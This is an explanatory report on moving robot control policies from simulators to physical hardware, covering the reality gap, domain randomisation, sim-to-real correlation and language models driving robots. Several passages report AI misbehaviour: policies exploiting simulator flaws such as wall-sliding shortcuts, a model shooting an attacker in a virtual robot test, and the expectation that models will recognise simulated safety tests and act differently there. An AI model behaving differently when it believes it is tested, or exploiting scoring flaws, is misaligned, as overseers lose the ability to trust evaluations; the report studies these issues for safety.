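# Moving Embodied Agents from Simulation to the Physical World, and Telling Them Which World They Are In

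## Simulated training, physical deployment and what the agent knows about where it is

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a body. The body may be a physical machine, such as a robot arm or a drone, or it may exist only in a simulator, which is software that computes what the agent would sense and what its actions would cause. Developers train many robots in simulators and then run the trained systems on hardware, a step that roboticists call sim-to-real transfer. Movements that worked in simulation may then fail on the machine, and a restart no longer undoes damage. The next questions are whether the agent can tell which world it is in and whether it would act differently if it could.

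In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with seven joints to push a puck to a target spot. Roughly every 0.04 seconds, the controller receives an observation, which consists of 52 numbers giving the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the gripper, and the position, orientation and speed of the puck. It then outputs an action, which consists of seven small changes to the angles the joints should take up. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that the puck ends up near the target more often. Each attempt, or episode, lasts about four seconds. The simulator then returns the arm to its starting pose and places the puck at a new random spot, undoing anything that went wrong.

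Training used about 100 million samples, which took some eight hours to simulate on 100 processor cores. At 0.04 seconds a sample, one physical arm would have needed about 46 days of continuous pushing, and somebody would have had to put the puck back a million times. Simulation is also safer. A learning agent has to try things out, and some of what it tries will endanger a physical robot or its surroundings, whereas a simulator only needs to be reset. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), adds that simulated data cost a fraction of what physical data cost, and that developers can repeat a simulated experiment exactly, which they cannot do with a physical robot.

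Peng and colleagues then ran their networks on a real arm without further training, using a motion-capture system to locate the puck. A network trained in a simulator with fixed settings failed in all 10 trials. A network of the same design, trained with simulator settings that varied from episode to episode, succeeded in 8 of 12 trials.

Failures of this kind are older than deep learning. In the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics bred robot controllers by artificial selection. *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1993) argued for this approach because designing controllers by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as complexity grows. Selection takes a great many trials, which pushed the field towards simulators, and in 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely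 on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They evolved small neural networks in a simulator with no noise in its sensors and motors, with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, or with twice as much, then loaded the networks onto the real robot. A run of 1,000 evaluations for obstacle avoidance took 40 minutes on a workstation and would have taken about 11 hours on the robot. One controller from the noise-free simulator scored well by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which kept it circling the arena. The real Khepera never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and, because its network was blind on one side, ran into things. Too much noise also caused failures. One light-seeking network relied on the extra noise to move forward, and on the real robot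 it jittered from side to side. Simulated and real behaviour matched best at the measured noise level, with average scores of about 8 out of 10 against 5.4 to 6.8 for the other settings, though the experimenters scored the match by eye and had five runs per setting.

### Different effects, permanent harm

The ninety-degree turner failed because the same action had a different effect. In Aljalbout and colleagues' notation, the physical world has a transition rule *T*<sub>r</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of the next state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and an observation rule *O*<sub>r</sub>(*z* | *s*), which gives the probability that the sensors return reading *z* in that state. A simulator approximates both with *T*<sub>s</sub> and *O*<sub>s</sub>. A policy that has learned under *T*<sub>s</sub> picks the actions that work well under *T*<sub>s</sub>,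 including any that work well only because the approximation is wrong. Peng and colleagues sent the same sequence of target positions to a simulated arm and the real one, and the joints followed clearly different paths. All such differences between the simulator and the physical world make up the reality gap.

Which world the agent is in also matters because harm that is temporary in simulation may be permanent in the physical world. Even if the simulator were perfect, with *T*<sub>s</sub> equal to *T*<sub>r</sub> in every detail, a simulated arm that smashed its gripper would get a new one at the next reset, and a physical arm would not. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory to test robots for dangerous behaviour, call direct contact with the environment the most dangerous property of AI that acts physically, because it often makes the consequences of an action irreversible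 (Effective Altruism Forum, 2026).

The division into effects and permanence is this report's own. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the reality gap by component (dynamics, perception, actuation, system design) and treat danger to the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby as a possible result of a failed transfer. This report separates effects from permanence because a robot can face one without much of the other. For example, a robot that handles foam blocks on a padded floor is subject to the full physics of the real world but can break very little. The two also require different knowledge. To get the puck to its target, the agent needs to know how slippery the table is, but not whether the table is real. It does need to know whether a person is really there when it decides whether to push the puck off the edge onto somebody's foot.

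### Motor policies and language models

Peng's network is a learned motor policy, which outputs only movements, many times a second. Some motor policies also accept a written instruction alongside the camera images, and roboticists call these vision-language-action models. A language model, by contrast, takes in text and often images and produces text. It plans the task or issues commands that other software carries out. Andon Labs, whose researchers had language models run a robot vacuum cleaner, calls the motor policy the "executor" and the language model the "orchestrator", according to Tom's Hardware's *Stressed-out AI-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown*.

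The boundary is more a matter of habit and speed than of principle. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, let language models control robots by setting forces at the joints, writing a control program, training a motor policy, or steering a finished policy with commands such as a forward speed. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed 0.2 to 0.4. For direct control, the researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out its next command, but a physical robot would keep falling during that time.

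An arm bolted to a table cannot fall over, so slowness matters less there. Even so, the best model in that study completed only 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when it controlled the arm directly. Newer models do better, at least on other tasks. In a test by the company Robocurve, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra positioned two physical arms through a software interface and finished 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted. A vision-language-action model in the same test finished 6 of 71. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a language model used with a robot only gives advice.

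"Knowing which world it is in" means something different for each kind of controller. For a motor policy, it means receiving an input that alters motor commands. The simplest such input is a one-hot label of two numbers, (1, 0) for simulated and (0, 1) for physical. During training, (0, 1) always accompanies physical data, and the network learns which motor commands go with it. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, found that the label improved the performance of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, in experiments where a second simulator stood in for reality. The network cannot learn from the label alone that a broken physical camera stays broken, unless training has penalized breaking it.

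A language model's belief about which world it is in alters its judgement. Here "belief" means what the model states or what experimenters can measure, and implies nothing about an inner life. Telling the model that the world is simulated may change what it orders the arm to do, but does not make the arm more accurate. A Romanian news article, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot* (2026), describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 controlled a virtual armed robot. The model shot an attacker in 7 of 10 runs, but in only 1 of 10 when told that the events were simulated. The sample is small, and the effect is the opposite of the obvious guess that a model would shoot more readily when nobody could get hurt.

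Studies of whether an agent moves better when it knows which world it is in therefore provide little evidence about whether that knowledge changes what harm it will risk, and vice versa. Wei's block-pushing policies had no dangerous option to refuse, and the shooting experiment measured a choice without a physical arm whose accuracy could be checked.

### Mistaking one world for the other

An agent can mistake the physical world for a simulation, or the reverse, and so can the people and machines around it.

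The two errors look similar in a motor policy. The policy pushes the puck with a force suited to the wrong friction, so the puck stops short or slides past its target. How much this matters depends on what is near the puck.

When an agent has to judge which world it is in, mistaking the physical world for a simulation is usually the more harmful error. Suppose an action gains *b* in either world and does damage *h* only in the physical one, and let *p* be the probability that the world is physical. The action is worth taking only if *b* > *p* × *h*. If the damage is a thousand times the gain, the agent has to be more than 99.9% sure that it is in a simulator before acting. Mistaking a simulation for the physical world usually wastes a little time and leads to some needless caution. The important exception is when simulated data reach a person or machine with the power to act physically, because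 a false alarm can then set off a real response.

The sum also makes recklessness in simulators look better than it is, because it treats simulated damage as harmless, which it often isn't. A developer who uses a simulator to prepare a robot for a task wants the policy to learn not to break things, and a policy that has smashed many simulated cups without losing points will carry the habit over to the physical robot.

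An agent that correctly recognises a simulation can also cause problems for whoever is testing it. Alt and colleagues expect that advanced models will notice when a simulated safety test "looks and feels" simulated and behave differently in it, so good behaviour in the test would predict little about behaviour on hardware. They argue by analogy with language models that recognise tests, and they report no experiment on robots. If they are right, developers have a reason to hide from a language model whether it is in a simulation, even though Wei's results suggest giving a motor policy that information.

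### Tolerating, inferring, being told

Domain randomisation aims to produce an agent that can work without knowing whether it is in a simulator or the physical world. The developer trains the policy across many simulators with varied settings, so that the same behaviour works in all of them. Peng and colleagues varied 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm, the height of the table and the friction of the puck, which ranged from 0.1 to 5. With luck, a policy trained this way can handle the physical table as one more variation.

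An agent can also infer the physical conditions it is in from what happens when it acts. The randomised network that succeeded in two thirds of its trials had no memory and reacted only to the present moment. Peng and colleagues gave another network a memory of its recent observations and actions, from which it could work out how the arm and the puck were responding. It succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, though with so few trials the size of the advantage is uncertain. In simulation, the agent would not need to infer these conditions, because the software holds the true settings. Peng and colleagues passed those settings to the part of the training procedure that estimates how well an action will turn out, but withheld them from the policy because nobody could have supplied them on the physical table.

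Such a network infers friction, mass and delay. It doesn't have to infer that the world is physical, and that information would not help it push a puck. Some policies still learn to distinguish simulation from the physical world. Wei and colleagues trained networks on simulated and physical data together, and could then tell from the networks' internal activity which of the two an input came from. The distinction was useful because their task required different movements in each world.

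The remaining option is to tell the agent which world it is in, through a world label, a sentence in a language model's instructions, or a flag in a data stream. This is easy and quick and needs no evidence from the surroundings, but it makes the agent depend on whoever sets the label. If the label is false, a policy that relies on it will produce movements for the wrong world from the first step. A policy that has only learned to tolerate uncertainty avoids this error because it doesn't commit to an answer about which world it is in.

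The same options exist for the risk of harm, but with different tradeoffs. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can treat all damage as permanent. This avoids the worse of the two errors, but it gives up the freedom to fail without lasting damage, which is one of the reasons for building the simulator. Inference works less well for harm than for friction. An agent can learn how slippery a table is from a few pushes, but a good enough simulator gives the same readings as the physical world until something breaks, when it is too late for the answer to help.

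## How a simulated world differs from the physical one

No simulator yet gives a robot the same readings as the physical world. To run fast enough for training, simulators replace most of the physics with approximations that take less computation, and Aljalbout and colleagues match each approximation to the error it tends to cause on the robot. The physics gap consists of errors that give the same action a different effect, and the visual gap consists of errors that make the same scene look different. This distinction also matters when developers train one policy on data from both worlds.

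### Contact, motors, sensors, appearance and people

When a simulated gripper closes on a cup, the simulator must calculate the contact forces between them. It usually reduces the contact to a few points, or to springs and dampers, between simplified shapes such as spheres and convex blocks. For friction, it typically applies Coulomb's rule, under which the surfaces don't slide as long as |*f*<sub>t</sub>| ≤ *μf*<sub>n</sub>, where *f*<sub>t</sub> is the sideways force, *f*<sub>n</sub> is the force pressing the surfaces together, and *μ* is a fixed number for that pair of materials. The forces that satisfy this rule form a cone, which many simulators replace with a flat-sided pyramid because it is quicker to compute.

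Real materials deform under pressure, their friction changes with sliding speed, and a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. A simulator's contact model may not capture these effects, so a policy that grips a simulated cup just firmly enough may drop the real one. Even an accurate model may use the wrong values for mass and friction, which are hard to measure and change over time. A policy trained on the wrong values pushes objects too far or not far enough. Most simulators also treat the robot's parts as perfectly rigid, but real parts bend and vibrate under load, and real joints have some play.

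Most simulated motors deliver the commanded force instantly and exactly. Real motors lag, and very small commands may produce no movement at all. Commands also pass through the manufacturer's control software and drive electronics, which often apply filters and current limits that the robot's users cannot inspect. Battery voltage drops under load and with age, which reduces the available force, so the real motors may be unable to make a fast movement that worked in simulation. Messages between the robot's computers can also arrive late or not at all. If a robot moves at one metre per second and its position data is 50 milliseconds old, it is 5 cm from the position its policy is using. These problems usually cause late or jerky movements, and at high speed they may make the robot unstable.

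Simulated sensors produce cleaner data than real ones. A basic simulated camera has a perfect lens and captures the whole image at once, while many real cameras record the rows of an image one after another, which distorts anything that moves. Simulated depth cameras compute distances directly from the scene's geometry, often without the missing patches and ambient-light interference that affect real ones. Many simulators add an independent random error to each reading, with a fixed typical size. A policy with memory can average out much of this error, because the mean of *n* readings has a typical error √*n* times smaller than that of a single reading. Real errors depend on temperature, lighting, surfaces and motion, and they persist from one reading to the next, so averaging removes much less of them.

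Navigating agents in the simulator Habitat received their exact location and heading. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) moved such agents onto LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot whose position estimate, based on its wheels and motion sensors, was off by about 40 cm on average. To succeed, the robot had to stop within 20 cm of its goal. The researchers replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which cut the error to about 7 cm.

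Simulators render scenes from digital models with simplified shapes, generic materials and tidy layouts. They leave out fine textures, subtle reflections and much of the variety of real lighting, so a robot trained in simulation may fail to recognise an object or get lost in a real room. Many developers give the policy depth images instead of colour images, because depth is easier to simulate convincingly. Others randomly vary textures and lighting during training, a form of domain randomisation.

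Simulated people are even less realistic. They usually follow set paths and have a few basic reactions to the robot, while real people respond to context and often behave irrationally. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about people. For example, a delivery robot trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside could learn to clear its way by driving straight at them. On a real pavement, it could then hit someone who is looking at a phone and doesn't move.

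### How a policy comes to exploit the errors

A policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can perform about as well in the physical world as in the simulator, even when the reality gap is large. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap of a policy *π* as |*J*<sub>s</sub>(*π*) − *J*<sub>r</sub>(*π*)|, where *J*<sub>s</sub> is its expected score in the simulator and *J*<sub>r</sub> its expected score in the physical world.

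Training in a simulator tends to widen the gap between a policy's performance in simulation and in the physical world, because it also rewards actions that work only because of the simulator's errors. Suppose *J*<sub>s</sub>(*π*) = *J*<sub>r</sub>(*π*) + *e*(*π*), where *J*<sub>s</sub> and *J*<sub>r</sub> are the performance of policy *π* in the simulator and in the physical world, and *e* is the amount by which the simulator overestimates performance. The longer training searches for the highest *J*<sub>s</sub>, the more chances it has to find a behaviour with a large *e*.

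Kadian and colleagues found a clear case of such a difference in the Habitat simulator. The agent had to reach a point given by its coordinates, and it could move forward 0.25 m, turn 30 degrees or stop. A failed episode scored zero. A successful one scored *l* / max(*p*, *l*), where *l* is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the distance the agent travelled. When an agent hit a wall, it slid along it without penalty. Many simulators and game engines work this way because it makes control smoother for human players. Habitat measured the distance travelled as a straight line between the start and end of each step, even if the agent had slid around an obstacle. That line could pass through the obstacle, so the recorded route could be shorter than any route open to a real robot.

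The agents trained for 500 million steps in simulation, and some learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. The real robot, LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it on contact, so it stayed against the wall when it tried the same shortcut.

### Whether simulated scores predict physical ones

To find out how far simulated scores could be trusted, Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 m and loaded the copy into Habitat. They ran nine agents through 15 routes, three times each, in both worlds. The 405 physical runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute. The researchers then calculated what they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

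SRCC = Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)(*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the score of agent *i* in simulation, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its score on the robot, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all agents. A value near 1 means an agent with a better simulated score usually does better on the robot, and a value near 0 means the simulated score doesn't help predict the score on the robot.

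With sliding on, the SRCC was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for the path score, which takes path length into account. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success on the robot varied widely. Three agents had path scores of 0.80 or 0.81 in the simulator, but 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58 on the robot. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings. The best had sliding off and no noise added to the agent's movements. It raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from nine. The original settings had no movement noise either, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off.

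It is odd that adding no noise worked best, since the Khepera experiments of 1995 found the closest match at the measured noise level. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model, which came from other researchers' measurements, did not fit their conditions. The improvement is also uncertain, because a correlation of 0.844 from nine agents is compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.97 by the usual approximation, and the researchers picked the settings using the same agents in the same room.

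The sliding problem has been solved, but the correlation between simulated and real performance still depends heavily on the simulator. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 for a standard set of simulated tasks, meaning that systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse on real robots. Simulations built to mirror the real set-up gave 0.895. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network as the simulator and reports 0.989 across eight policies.

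A simulator's average correlation with physical results can hide large differences between types of test. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators against 1,115 physical runs, using five vision-language-action models on tabletop tasks. The average correlations were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. The simulator that averaged 0.73 scored 0.99 when the experimenters reworded the instructions but only 0.24 when they changed how the scene looked. On the physical robot, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble, and only one simulator reproduced that pattern. Training the policies a little more in that simulator raised its average to 0.88, but too much extra training made the pattern of failures less realistic.

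A high correlation does not mean equal performance either. If every policy scored 30 points lower on the robot than in simulation, the SRCC would still be 1. In *DREAM* (2026), tests in simulated copies of a robot's workspace ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below physical success in all but one case. Such a simulation is good enough for choosing a policy, but it would give a poor estimate of how often that policy fails on the robot.

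### Searching a real building

Recent work on a robot that looks for household and office objects shows how hard it is even to compare the two rates. *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (Scicluna, Paul and Alempijevic, 2026) describes a system that recognises the objects in view, estimates which kind of room each belongs in, and heads for unexplored areas near objects likely to share a room with the target. The system was tested in Habitat. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) reports running it on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, with the open-source robot software ROS 2 and Nav2 connecting the search policy to the robot and planning its paths.

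| | Simulation (Scicluna and colleagues) | Physical robot (Chua and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 in 20 indoor scenes | 66 on part of one university floor |
| Targets | 6 kinds, large or medium | 11 kinds, 3 of them small |
| Distance that counts as reaching the target | 1 m | 1.4 m |
| Step limit | 500 | 250 to detect the target |
| Range of depth camera | 5 m | 3 m |
| Robot's position | supplied by the simulator | estimated from sensors |
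| Success rate | 53.9% | 45.5% |

The difference is 8.4 percentage points, but with 66 trials chance alone could move the physical rate by about 12 points either way. The different rules also narrow the gap in one way and widen it in another. In simulation, 14.6% of the episodes required the robot to change floors, which the system could not do. Leaving those out would raise the simulated rate to about 63% and widen the gap. But the physical robot also had to look for small objects, which it found in only 5 of 18 trials, compared with 18 of 24 for large ones.

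The physical system also differed slightly from the simulated one. Chua and colleagues removed an image-processing stage that was too slow to run in real time. They also lowered the confidence needed to accept a detection, because motion blur and camera distortion had made the robot miss things as big as wheelie bins.

Of the 36 failures, 15 ended at the wrong object and 14 ran out of time. In five more, the robot entered an area the experimenters had declared off limits. In the last two, the depth camera did not detect the glass wall of an office, so the policy chose a destination inside the office and the planning software drew a path through the glass. Spot's own collision detection did not react, and an operator stopped the robot before it reached the wall.

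### Language models on simulated and physical bodies

Berman and colleagues found that a language model's score depended as much on the robot and how the model controlled it as on the model itself. On a composite of most of their simulated tests, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 0.389 and the weakest, Claude Opus 4, scored 0.115. No model got the simulated humanoid up from the floor. When models only had to steer a walking policy around a simulated course, the best score was 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks.

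The models did better with a robot arm when they supervised a vision-language-action model and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, however, they all did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because they also overrode good movements. Simple information about position helped more than most extra images. Mythos Preview's success rate when controlling the arm directly rose from 6% to 32% on ten tasks when it had a cursor that showed the object and distance at a chosen point in the camera image.

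Some of these scores relied on retries without consequences. On the simplest control tasks, newer models were mostly no better than older ones on the first attempt but outperformed them on later attempts. In the balancing tests, the researchers reset the robot after each attempt, and few models balanced it robustly the first time. A physical robot would fall on each failed attempt.

Berman and colleagues also let models control a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They ran too few trials to give success rates, but they say the anecdotal results broadly matched the simulated findings. When asked to walk up to a table about 25 feet away, many models stopped too far from it, as they had in simulation. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. Some missed a turning, and others incorrectly inferred that they had already taken it.

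The physical runs also involved clutter and reflections. Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin to the left of the crosshair drawn on its camera image and concluded that the bin was out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the target table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped the robot. Chua's robot had a different problem with glass, because its depth camera saw through the glass wall as if nothing were there. To train a robot to handle glass, a developer would have to simulate both the reflections and the depth camera's failure to detect the glass.

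### Damage that a success rate does not count

In the object-search trials, wandering about until time ran out and heading for a glass wall each count as one failure. Successful runs can do damage too. Kadian and colleagues ended any episode with more than 40 collisions to protect the robot, but an agent that bumped into obstacles 30 times and then stopped at the goal would have counted as a success. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, some of them critical on a real robot. The SRCC for success also leaves out damage, because it compares only how often policies succeed in each world.

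Expected damage per attempt is Σ*p*<sub>k</sub>*h*<sub>k</sub>, where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of outcome *k* and *h*<sub>k</sub> is the harm it does. Simulators rarely include *h*<sub>k</sub>, because someone would have to model what breaks and how much harm that does. A small number of physical trials gives a poor estimate of *p*<sub>k</sub> when the outcome is rare. If an accident never happens in 66 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 22 attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level.

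Chua and colleagues also give an adjusted success rate of 50.8%, which excludes the five trials that ended in off-limits areas and the two that ended on the way to the glass. This is a reasonable measure of how well the robot searches, but the two trials in which it headed for the glass matter more than the other 64 to somebody deciding whether to let it run unattended.

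## Controllers that are not told: randomised training and adaptation

A world label is of little use to a policy trained entirely in simulation. The label would be "simulated" in every episode, so the network could never learn what to do differently when it was "physical". On the robot, the policy has to move correctly for a particular friction, mass and motor delay, which the label doesn't specify. The label also stays the same when the robot picks up a heavy load or its joints wear out. A policy that tolerates such differences, or measures them as it moves, can do without the label.

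### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation aims at tolerance. Let *ξ* be one complete set of simulator settings, *ν* the distribution from which the developer draws such sets, and *J*<sub>ξ</sub>(*π*) the expected score of policy *π* in a simulator with settings *ξ*. Training looks for

*π*\* = arg max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>ξ∼ν</sub>[*J*<sub>ξ</sub>(*π*)]

which is the policy with the highest average score over all the simulators. It approaches this average one episode at a time. The software draws a set of settings, say a friction of 0.3 and a puck of 250 grams, and runs an episode with them. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that scored well become more likely, and the software draws new settings for the next episode. The policy never receives the settings themselves.

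Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomised only the appearance of the simulation. They trained networks to find the position of an object on a table from a single camera image. In the crude simulated training images, every surface had a random flat colour, gradient or check pattern, and the lights, the camera position and up to ten other objects on the table changed from image to image. In 480 webcam pictures of eight geometric shapes on a real table, the networks located the shapes to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot that used two of the networks to find its target picked it up in 38 of 40 attempts.

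These networks were robust only to what the simulator had varied. Accuracy dropped sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures. When Tobin and colleagues left distractor objects out of the training scenes, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

A network can ignore an object's texture when its task is to find the object's position, because the right answer is the same for every texture. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states formally that if the correct output is independent of the randomised property, training encourages the network to make predictions that don't depend on that property. This reasoning doesn't apply to friction, because the right action depends on how much friction there is.

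Suppose a robot has to flick a puck so that it slides 30 cm, and the table has a friction coefficient of 0.2 in half of the simulators and 0.4 in the other half. The puck slides a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its launch speed, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, so at the same launch speed it goes twice as far on the slippery table as on the rough one. If training minimises the average squared miss, the best single launch speed sends the puck 36 cm on the slippery table and 18 cm on the rough one, missing the target on both. A policy trained for only one of the tables would hit the target on that table.

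### Ranges that widen by themselves

Wider ranges force the policy to compromise more, but ranges that are too narrow may leave out the physical robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) had the training software set the ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their robot at OpenAI was a five-fingered hand with 20 motorised joints. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network only had to turn them without dropping the cube.

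The researchers began with system identification, which means estimating physical properties from observed motion. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, then tuned the simulated joints until the recorded positions matched as closely as possible. They matched the cube only roughly and relied on randomisation for the rest.

Training then started in a single simulator with these settings. From time to time, the software picked one setting, such as gravity, fixed it at the upper or lower end of its current range, drew the other settings at random, and recorded how many goals the policy achieved. Once it had enough results for that end, it averaged them. It moved the end outwards by a fixed step if the average was above an upper threshold, and inwards if the average was below a lower one. The policy therefore trained on conditions close to the limit of its ability. By the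 end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The policy had gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the benefit on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. They compared two policies with the same network, training time and computing power. In simulation, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in a row and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, over 10 trials each, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. A policy with automatic ranges and much longer training reached 32.0. A policy with hand-set ranges from the team's previous study had averaged 18.8 at the time but averaged only 4.0 when they ran it again, presumably because they had since changed both the hand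 and the simulator.

The cube test was a sequence of 43 moves, with 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 moves. The best policy averaged 26.8, completing at least half of the sequence in 6 of 10 trials and all of it in 2. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the cameras had to supply the angles as well, the same policy completed half of the sequence in 2 trials and never finished it. Randomisation had transferred a very difficult skill to hardware without physical training data, but the hand still dropped the cube or got stuck in most trials.

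Randomisation made the network that located the cube in the camera images less accurate on simulated images but much more accurate on real ones. Without randomisation, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4.0° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

### Memory as a measuring instrument

The puck policy misses on both tables because it has only one flick. If it could flick again, the distance the puck slid the first time would reveal the friction, and the second flick could have the right speed. To use that information, the policy needs to remember what it did and what happened next. In the general theory set out by Aljalbout and colleagues, the agent holds a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and updates it from past actions and observations. Instead of an explicit belief, most trained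 policies carry a set of numbers from one step to the next, and training shapes what these numbers record.

The cube policy had such a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues tested its role in 10,000 simulated trials. The hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later flips, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When the researchers wiped the memory after the tenth flip, the hand slowed down again. When they left the memory intact and changed the physics, the hand both slowed down and failed more often, probably because the policy was still acting on its memory of the old physics.

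They also trained a small separate network to predict the simulator's settings from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, its predictions were no better than chance. Within about ten seconds, it correctly identified whether the cube was larger or smaller than average in over 80% of cases. For the cube's mass, it was right only 50 to 60% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers suggest that mass matters less for the task because the hand turns the cube slowly. Nobody had trained the policy to record any physical property, but it seems to have kept information about those that improved its score.

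Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that a policy with memory can do well on the robot without a single physical trial, under certain assumptions. They suppose that there are *M* simulated worlds, that the physical world is exactly one of them, and that training has found the policy with the best average score. They then measure how much that policy loses in the physical world compared with the best policy anyone could have designed for it:

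Gap(*π*) = max<sub>π′</sub> *J*<sub>r</sub>(*π*′) − *J*<sub>r</sub>(*π*)

Over an episode of *H* steps, the gap is at most of the order of *D*√(*M*³*H* log(*MH*)), where *D* is an upper limit on the average number of steps an agent needs to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. Leaving the logarithm aside, this limit grows with the square root of *H*, so if the robot works four times as long, the limit on the total gap only doubles and the limit per step halves. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the agent can find out which world it is in, and the total gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of *H*.

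The proof for clearly different worlds uses a simple agent that first tries the actions whose effects differ between the worlds. It discards the worlds that don't fit what it sees, then follows the best policy for the one that remains. Suppose this agent loses at most *C* in any world. The trained policy has the best average score, so its total loss over all *M* worlds is at most *MC*. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the physical world alone is also at most *MC*. A policy without memory cannot rule out worlds in this way, and in the worst case its loss per step never shrinks.

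Simulators leave out many effects, so it is a strong assumption that the physical world is one of the simulated ones. When settings vary continuously, as they do in practice, Chen and colleagues instead assume that a reasonable share of the simulators lie close to the physical world, and their upper limit on the loss grows as that share shrinks. Doubling the range of each of ten independent settings could shrink the share about a thousandfold. Yet the robot hand did better on hardware as its ranges widened. Probably either the limit was far above the true loss, or the narrower ranges did not cover the physical hand at all, in which case the theorem didn't apply to them.

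*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) separates measuring physical conditions from controlling the robot. Its method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains legged robots in two stages, both in simulation. In the first stage, one network compresses the simulator's true settings, such as friction and the weight of the load, into a short list of numbers. A second network, the base policy, learns to walk using this list and the robot's state, so it learns to use information about its surroundings while that information is correct.

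In the second stage, a third network called the adaptation module learns to produce the same list from only the robot's recent states and actions. The simulator can compute the correct list at every moment, so the module can learn directly from its errors. The true settings are unavailable on the physical robot, so the adaptation module replaces the first network and keeps updating the list while the robot walks. Kumar and colleagues ran the controller on the A1, a small four-legged robot, without further training, and the robot crossed rocks, sand, stairs and slippery ground.

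The list doesn't have to contain friction or weight in any recognisable form. Two combinations of settings that require the same steps can share the same numbers.

### A direct comparison on a pushing robot

None of this shows that explicit estimates improve on plain randomisation. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a physical robot. The paper calls the hidden physical settings the context. A network called the context estimator takes recent transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and outputs an estimate *ĉ* of the context. The policy then chooses its action from the current state and *ĉ*.

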